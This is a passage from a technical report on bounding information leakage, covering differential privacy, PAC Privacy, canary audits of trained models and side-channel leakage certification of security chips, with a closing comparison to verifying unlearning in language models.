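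### When the average is small and the leak is complete

A low average leakage per record can hide many complete leaks in a large release. Suppose an organisation releases a million records, each linked to a 20-bit secret, which is about as hard to guess as a six-digit code. The sanitiser prints the secret in full for one record in 1,000 and reveals nothing about the others. The average leakage is only 0.02 bits per record, but 1,000 secrets are exposed. An evaluator who inspects 500 records at random has a 61% chance of finding no leaks. *Information-theoretic Estimation of the Risk of Privacy Leaks* (2025) warns that breaches can happen when mutual information is small, and recommends a worst-case measure.

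Differential privacy limits the worst case. It uses the same inequality, with ε and δ, as approximate unlearning, but applies it to what a system would release from any two databases that differ in one record.

With δ = 0, the definition rules out the faulty sanitiser, because the sanitiser could print the secret under one database but not the other. With δ = 0.001, the definition allows a system to print each record with a probability of one in 1,000. Even δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow an average of ten complete exposures in a million records, so developers need a δ far below one divided by the number of records.

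Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, express a similar guarantee as mutual information. If X_i is one person's record and Y is the release, they require

I(X_i; Y | all other records) ≤ ε nats

for every record and every possible probability distribution over databases. The condition also assumes a reader who already knows every record but one.

An estimate from samples can't establish the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee concerns the highest mutual information over all distributions and the samples come from only one. Even a perfect estimate would be only a lower bound on that maximum.

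Cuff and Yu proved that their condition is weaker than differential privacy with δ = 0 but at least as strong as the version that allows δ > 0. A system with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 leaks at most 0.01 nats by their measure. Conversely, a limit of μ nats guarantees only differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = √(2μ), which gives δ = 0.14 for a limit of 0.01 nats. Guaranteeing δ = 10⁻⁵ this way would require a limit of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats.

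Taking the maximum over records catches a leak that always affects the same person, however large the database. But mutual information still averages over the system's randomness. Cuff and Yu give the example of a system that publishes a record in full with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. For a 20-bit record and a δ of 0.001, the mutual information is at most 0.02 bits, or 0.014 nats, so the system would pass a limit of 0.02 nats.

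Assuming the reader knows all the other records can also hide a leak. In another of their examples, every record in a large database holds the same bit, and the system publishes the average with a little noise. The average reveals the bit, so a reader who knew nothing beforehand learns almost 1 bit about every person. The conditional mutual information is still zero, because a reader who knows the other records can already infer the last one.

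If the records are independent, Cuff and Yu's limit also covers readers who know less. Documents about the same person or event are rarely independent. Differential privacy can protect what one document adds to a collection, but not a fact that many of the documents repeat.

### Noise that gives an upper bound

PAC Privacy accepts an assumption about the data in return for an upper bound on mutual information. The first part of the name stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, considered neural estimates of mutual information but rejected them because they provide no high-confidence bound. Their basic method instead works as follows:

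1. Draw many random datasets, for example by choosing random halves of a pool of records.
2. Run the same computation on each dataset and measure how much the output varies.
3. Run the computation on the real dataset and add Gaussian noise scaled to that variation.

If the output is a single number with variance V across datasets, and the noise has variance N, then

I(dataset; noisy output) ≤ ½ ln(1 + V/N) nats.

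The bound holds for any shape of output distribution, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. Computing it requires an estimate of the output's variance, but not of mutual information. If the noise has 100 times the variance of the output, the bound is 0.005 nats.

Xiao and Devadas also prove that no attack can improve on prior guessing by more than the mutual information permits. Let s be the attacker's success rate after seeing the release and p the best possible rate before it. Then

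s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ I.

With a limit of 0.005 nats, someone who had a 50% chance of guessing whether a record was in the dataset can reach at most 55%. The maximum also depends on the starting chance. With a limit of 1 nat, an attacker who starts with a 1% chance of identifying a record could reach 36%.

This meets the definition of a certificate, and a developer can check most of its assumptions. The output must have a known maximum size, so that enough simulations can measure its variation to within a stated error. The noise must remain in the release. The dataset must be a random draw from a distribution that the developer can sample. Developers can arrange this by choosing the records at random, but the guarantee then covers only what the release reveals about that choice. If an attacker has further knowledge, the developer must account for it in both the mutual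 information and the starting success rate.

The method adds noise to numbers, so it doesn't apply directly to a redacted document. *QuanText* (2026) offers a worst-case bound for a different kind of text release, in which the secret is a property of the whole dataset, such as the share of customers who complained. It randomises the numbers that describe the dataset before releasing text. Suppose each number can take 8 values, and none has a probability above 1/4, whatever the true number is. The bound is then log₂(8/4), or 1 bit, for each number. This calculation covers the simplest case, which requires that the text itself add nothing about the secret.

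### Later versions of PAC Privacy

The original bound can be much higher than the true mutual information. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, proved that the two are equal only when the noisy output is Gaussian. Otherwise, the gap equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the noisy output from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.

Zhang and Vorobeychik use this fact to turn a neural lower bound into part of a valid upper bound. They train a critic to estimate the gap with the Donsker-Varadhan formula, subtract a margin for sampling error, and then subtract the result from the original upper bound. If the original bound is 0.10 nats and the gap is at least 0.03 nats with 95% confidence, the mutual information is at most 0.07 nats with the same confidence. A weak critic may underestimate the gap, which makes the new bound looser but still correct. If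 it finds no gap, the bound stays at 0.10 nats.

The same paper's main method, SR-PAC, lacks this protection when it relies on a trained network. SR-PAC trains a decoder to recover the original data from the noisy output, then adjusts the noise until the decoder's remaining uncertainty reaches a target. An imperfect decoder is more uncertain than an ideal attacker, so the method could add too little noise and overestimate the privacy it provides.

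*SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) builds PAC Privacy into a database system. The system runs each query on many sampled versions of the database and adds noise whose variance equals the variance of the results divided by twice the permitted mutual information. For a limit of 0.005 nats, the noise again has 100 times the variance of the results.

Answering many questions is harder because a user can choose each one based on earlier answers. Limiting what each answer would reveal by itself doesn't limit what it reveals to someone who has seen the others. In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) solve this by tracking what an ideal attacker would believe after every answer and adjusting the noise to match. They prove that the limits for individual answers then add up to a valid limit for the whole sequence.

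They applied the method to image classifiers. They made 128 random selections of the training data, with each record in half of them, and trained a model on each selection. One selection, chosen at random, is the secret. All 128 models make a prediction for every query. If most of them agree, the answer reveals little about which model is in use and needs little noise.

The table gives their limits on how often an attacker can correctly tell whether a record was in the secret selection:

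| Permitted information per query (nats) | After 1 query | After 10,000 queries | After 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹² | 51.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 50.07% | 56.89% | 100% |
| 2⁻³² | 50.00% | 50.11% | 51.08% |

On CIFAR-10, the strictest setting still gave an accuracy of 87.79%, which is impressive because the limit applies to every attack on the answers, even one with unlimited computing power. However, the limit is an average over the random choices. A million queries at this setting may reveal 0.00023 nats in total, enough to expose the entire selection about once in 20,000 runs.

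Zhu and colleagues also labelled public images with 210,000 of the noisy answers and trained a new model on them. The model reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the limit on the same attack was 50.49%. Because training used only the noisy answers and public images, the data-processing inequality implies that the model's weights can't reveal more about the secret selection than the answers did. The developer can therefore publish the weights.

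### Planted secrets and privacy audits

Developers can plant secrets and look for them when no such proof is available, or when they want to check that their software matches one. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) credits Carlini and colleagues with the idea of adding unique, identifiable records, called "canaries", to the training data. The auditor decides at random which canaries to include and so knows their distribution.

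Early audits trained a model many times. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes an audit that needs only one training run. The auditor generates a set of canaries, such as 500 mislabelled images, and adds a random selection of them to the training data. After training, the auditor measures how well the model predicts each canary's label, then guesses that the canaries with the best predictions were included and those with the worst were not. The auditor may make no guess about the rest.

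The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε. Suppose a separate coin toss determines whether each of the 500 canaries is included, and δ is zero. If the auditor guesses 300 correctly, ε is at least 0.18 with 95% confidence. As in audits of unlearning, a bound above the developer's claimed ε shows a violation.

*UniAud* (2025) points out that the number of canaries limits how much an audit can prove, even if every guess is correct. In the example, 500 correct guesses out of 500 would prove only that ε is at least 5.1, although the true value could be infinite. The auditor also has to choose the number of guesses in advance or correct for trying several numbers. Otherwise, picking the highest of many lower bounds overstates the confidence.

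*Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2026) uses neural estimates, with confidence intervals for finite samples, to audit a variant of differential privacy based on Rényi divergence. But a privacy guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, and an audit tests only the pairs the auditor chose, so a low result may mean only that another pair would have given a higher one.

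The choice of canaries matters for the same reason. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports that the quality of an audit depends heavily on which canaries it uses, and finds good ones by estimating each record's influence on the model. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, a defence filtered out about 75% of the mislabelled images before they could affect the model, which greatly lowered the bound on ε. If the filter always runs, it does protect records that stand out in this way. But ordinary records pass through it, and the audit did not measure how much the model reveals about them.

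## How chip evaluators certify leakage with mutual information

Makers of security chips, such as those in bank cards, have to get them through an evaluation before selling them. Evaluators check, among other things, whether a chip leaks its secret key. A chip's power use and electromagnetic radiation vary slightly with the data it processes, so someone who records them during encryption may be able to work out the key. Evaluators use mutual information to measure how much the recordings reveal about the key. An estimate that is too low can make an insecure chip look safe.

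A trace is the recording of one encryption and can contain thousands of measurements. Attackers usually recover the key one byte at a time. To imitate them, an evaluator takes a copy of the chip, chooses the key and records many traces. The evaluator then trains a model that gives a probability to each of the 256 possible values of a key byte.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations*, use Fano's inequality to convert leaked information into a limit on every attack. To guess a uniformly random key byte with success rate s, an attacker needs at least

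8 − h(s) − (1 − s) × log₂ 255 bits.

For a 90% success rate, this is 6.73 bits. If the noise in each trace is independent, a set of traces reveals at most the sum of what each reveals alone. An attacker therefore needs at least about 670 traces from a chip that leaks 0.01 bits per trace. This bound protects the chip's owner only if the true leak is at most 0.01 bits per trace.

### Testing whether a model misses anything

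Durvaux, Standaert and Veyrat-Charvillon (2014), in *How to Certify the Leakage of a Chip?*, asked whether an evaluator's model extracts close to the maximum information. They separated two reasons it might fall short. Estimation errors come from having too few traces, while assumption errors come from the form of the model, such as treating noise as Gaussian when it isn't. More measurements reduce only the estimation errors.

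They recorded 256,000 traces from a small microcontroller running AES, a standard encryption method, with 1,000 traces for each value of one byte. To gauge estimation errors, they trained the model on nine-tenths of the traces, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different splits. Their test for assumption errors has four steps:

1. Use the trained model to generate simulated traces.
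2. Calculate the distances between pairs of simulated traces, and between simulated and real ones.
3. Measure how much the two sets of distances differ.
4. Work out how often so large a difference would arise by chance, with the same number of traces, if the model were correct.

One model fitted a separate Gaussian distribution to each value of the byte, and the other predicted the measurements from a formula with 17 terms. With more traces, the test detected assumption errors in the formula but none in the Gaussian model. The researchers concluded that the Gaussian model extracted nearly all the information available.

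This test falls short of a certificate. A model passes if the evaluator can't distinguish it from the chip using the available traces, and Durvaux and colleagues expect most models to fail eventually as traces accumulate. They concluded that the number of traces at which a model fails doesn't put an upper bound on how much information it misses. The test also covered only one or two of the about 10,000 measurements in each trace.

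### Perceived and hypothetical information

Bronchain, Hendrickx and colleagues (2019), in *Leakage Certification Revisited*, aimed to put numbers on the gap. Let Y be the secret value, L the trace, p the true probabilities and m the model's probabilities. They use two quantities:

perceived information = H(Y) + Σ p(y,l) log₂ m(y|l),

hypothetical information = H(Y) + Σ m(y,l) log₂ m(y|l).

Perceived information is how much information an attacker using this model would extract from the real chip. Hypothetical information is how much they would extract if the chip behaved exactly as the model predicts.

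Suppose the secret is one random bit and the trace is a single high or low reading that matches the secret 80% of the time. The true mutual information is 0.278 bits, as in the hospital example. The table shows both quantities for models that assume different rates of matching:

| Matching rate in the model | Perceived information (bits) | Hypothetical information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.146 | 0.029 |
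| 80% (correct) | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| 90% | 0.214 | 0.531 |
| 99% | −0.340 | 0.919 |

Perceived information never exceeds the true mutual information, however bad the model is. It is a difference of entropies, one of which, H(Y), the evaluator knows exactly. Evaluators estimate perceived information from a limited number of fresh traces, so a single estimate can exceed the true mutual information, even though the estimates don't exceed it on average. A lower confidence bound therefore needs a margin for sampling error.

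Hypothetical information can be too high or too low. In the first row, an overcautious model gives about a tenth of the true value, which is even lower than the perceived information. Bronchain and colleagues expected hypothetical information to be at least as high as perceived information for models that evaluators fit to traces. Masure, Cassiers and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators*, showed that it is sometimes lower.

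Their counterexample is a simulated chip with masking, a common defence that splits each secret value into two random-looking parts, much like the secret bit and the coin toss. They fitted Gaussian models at three noise levels. With the most noise, the perceived and hypothetical information both approached the true mutual information. With less noise, both stayed below it, and at one level the hypothetical information settled below the perceived information. An evaluator who treated the hypothetical information as an upper bound would have understated the leak.

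### An upper bound from observed frequencies

Bronchain and colleagues proved an upper bound for one kind of model, a table of observed frequencies. If the secret was 1 in seven of the ten traces with a certain reading, the table gives the value 1 a probability of 70% for that reading. On average over repeated samples, the hypothetical information calculated from this table is at least as large as the true mutual information. Observed frequencies always fit their own sample at least as well as the true probabilities do, so they make the traces look more informative than they are.

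A single sample can still give an estimate that is too low. Suppose 20 traces happen to contain ten high and ten low readings, and seven of each match the secret. The estimate is then 0.119 bits, less than half the true value of 0.278.

Masure and colleagues supply the missing confidence statement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result from N independent traces lies within

log₂ N × √(8 ln(4/δ) / N) bits

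of its average. An evaluator who adds this margin to the result gets an upper confidence bound on the true mutual information, which makes it a certificate. For 95% confidence, the margin is 0.12 bits with a million traces, and reducing it to 0.01 bits takes about 275 million.

The margin does not depend on how many measurements each trace contains, but the average excess does. It approaches half the number of cells in the frequency table divided by the number of traces, in nats. With 16 possible secrets and 16 possible levels for each measurement, the formula implies these requirements:

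| Measurements per trace | Cells in the table | Traces for an average excess of 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 300,000 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 4.7 million |
| 4 | about 1 million | 76 million |

Masure and colleagues simulated these four cases and found that the excess shrank at the rate the formula predicts. With 100 measurements, an evaluator would need more than 10^123 traces.

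If no trace repeats, the table assigns a probability of 100% to the secret that accompanied each trace. For a key byte, the bound is then the full 8 bits, however much the chip leaks. The random-labelling argument predicts this outcome for any valid bound.

### A bound for one family of models

Masure and colleagues therefore proposed a bound that covers only a chosen family of models, such as linear ones or neural networks of a certain size. They define learnable information as the highest perceived information that any model in the family can reach. For a secret of known distribution, this is the same as usable information. Their estimate of it is

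training information = H(Y) + average of log₂ m(y|l) over the training traces,

where m is the model in the family that fits those traces best. On average this is at least as large as the learnable information, for the same reason that a linear probe's training result can serve as an upper bound once the evaluator adds a margin.

They give three possible outcomes of an evaluation. If the perceived information is above the permitted leak, the chip fails. If the training information is below the permitted leak, they call the result "guaranteed security". If the permitted leak lies between the two, the evaluator can record more traces to narrow the gap.

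How fast the gap narrows depends on the family. If the family contains the true distribution, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For linear models, the number of traces required grows with the number of possible secrets times the number of measurements, so 100 measurements are manageable. For Gaussian models with a separate spread for each secret, the number of traces grows with the square of the number of measurements. If the true distribution is outside the family, the proven rate is slower, at 1/√N.

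The researchers tried this on a public set of 500,000 traces from an unprotected AES chip. They used 450,000 for training and kept 100 of the 1,250 measurements in each trace. With a linear model, 100,000 traces were enough to conclude that the chip leaked less than 0.1 bits per trace, and an evaluator could have predicted that number from the first 10,000 traces. But by Fano's inequality, a leak of 0.1 bits per trace could let an attacker recover a key byte with a 90% success rate after as few as 68 traces.

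"Guaranteed security" also overstates the result, because the guarantee covers only attackers who use the chosen family. In a simulation of a masked chip, a neural network could learn more than the two simpler models, though it needed at least a hundred times as many traces. An evaluator who relied on a simpler model would have missed part of the leak. In their talk at CHES 2023, a conference on cryptographic hardware, Masure and colleagues acknowledged that training information "loses connection to MI" (mutual information). They also mentioned work that applies MINE to chips, but left open whether it could provide an upper bound.

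### Estimating mutual information directly

Chowdhury, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Leakage Certification Made Simple*, estimate mutual information from distances between neighbouring traces, with a method that handles mixtures of discrete and continuous values. They argue that evaluators can do without hypothetical information, which they say requires sorting measurements into bins and works badly when a trace has many measurements. From their estimate, they subtract the information that a model extracts, which shows how far the model is from the best possible attack.

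In simulations with two and three measurements per trace, where they knew the true value, their estimator came closer to it than earlier methods did. They then selected 30 measurements from the traces of a real chip running unprotected AES and trained two neural networks on them. They estimated that both networks were far from extracting all the information.

If the estimate is right, relying on trained probes is risky, since two networks missed much of the information in the traces. But nobody knows the true value for a real chip, so the gap could also mean the estimate is too high. Chowdhury and colleagues rely on the estimator's consistency, which means that it approaches the true value as traces accumulate. As with MINE, though, an evaluator can't tell how many traces are enough. The method may well be more accurate than hypothetical information, but it gives no upper confidence bound.

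### Adding the attacker's computing power

A partial leak can be enough to recover a key, because the attacker can try the most likely candidates one after another. According to *What can Information Guess?* (2024), earlier formulas linking leaked information to the number of guesses did not address small leaks. In *Scalable Information Theoretic Evaluation of the Rank Statistics in Side-Channel Attacks*, Béguinot, Rioul and colleagues (2025) derive bounds that account for the noise, the number of traces and the number of keys the attacker can try. They report that the bounds are tight on simulated traces and on two public sets of real traces.

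A standard extension of Fano's inequality shows how computing power replaces information. Take a random 128-bit key and an attacker who wants a 50% chance of finding it:

| Keys the attacker can try | Least information needed (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63 |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 43 |
| 2^60 | 33 |

The same reasoning applies to a secret in a language model if an attacker can check guesses with little effort, as with a password. It applies less well to a step in making a toxin, where each check might require an experiment. The bounds also measure only the number of guesses. They assume an attacker who interprets the traces perfectly, so they leave out work such as fine-tuning a model until a hidden fact becomes readable.

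### Which conditions carry over to trained models

Chip evaluators rely on four conditions that make leakage easier to measure:

| Condition | On a chip | In a test of unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The secret has a known, uniform distribution | The evaluator picks keys at random | Possible with planted secrets, but not with facts from ordinary training data |
| Measurements are repeatable | Hundreds of thousands of traces | Easy for outputs and representations, but each sample of weights takes a training run |
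| Few dimensions matter | 1 to 100 selected measurements | Possible if the system releases only a few possible answers |
| Noise hides small differences | Physical noise in every trace | Possible in an online service, but not in ordinary published weights |

Bronchain and colleagues say that estimation becomes much easier because the distribution is known. Planting random secrets in the training data gives the same advantage. But a chip evaluator can load a new key and record another trace in moments, whereas changing a model's secrets requires retraining it. Planting many secrets in one model gives many samples, but they share the same weights and may interfere with each other, so theorems about independent traces don't automatically apply.

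Model evaluators have one advantage over chip evaluators, because every copy of a released neural network is identical. Two chips of the same design differ slightly, so a model trained on one chip may fit another badly.

Chip evaluators can also justify ignoring most of a trace. They know roughly when the chip processes each byte, and Durvaux and colleagues kept only the first two rounds of AES because signs of a single byte usually disappear after the first. A bound on the selected measurements covers the rest of the trace only if this physical reasoning is right. Nobody knows nearly as well where a language model stores a fact, so an evaluator who kept 100 of a layer's 4,096 numbers would have no good reason to believe that the others don't reveal it.

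Noise helps chip evaluators most directly because it limits what each measurement can reveal. Cheng and colleagues note that a measurement with Gaussian noise can reveal at most ½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) bits. The highest ratio in the public AES traces was 0.016, which limits a single measurement with that ratio to about 0.011 bits. Attackers can average out the noise, but only by recording more traces. A company that offers a model online can add fresh noise to each answer and limit the number of answers, but someone who downloads the weights reads the same exact numbers every time.

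A developer can therefore work under nearly the same conditions as a chip evaluator by running such a service, planting random secrets and returning one of a few possible answers. None of the four conditions holds for an evaluator who wants to know whether published weights still contain hazardous knowledge from pretraining.
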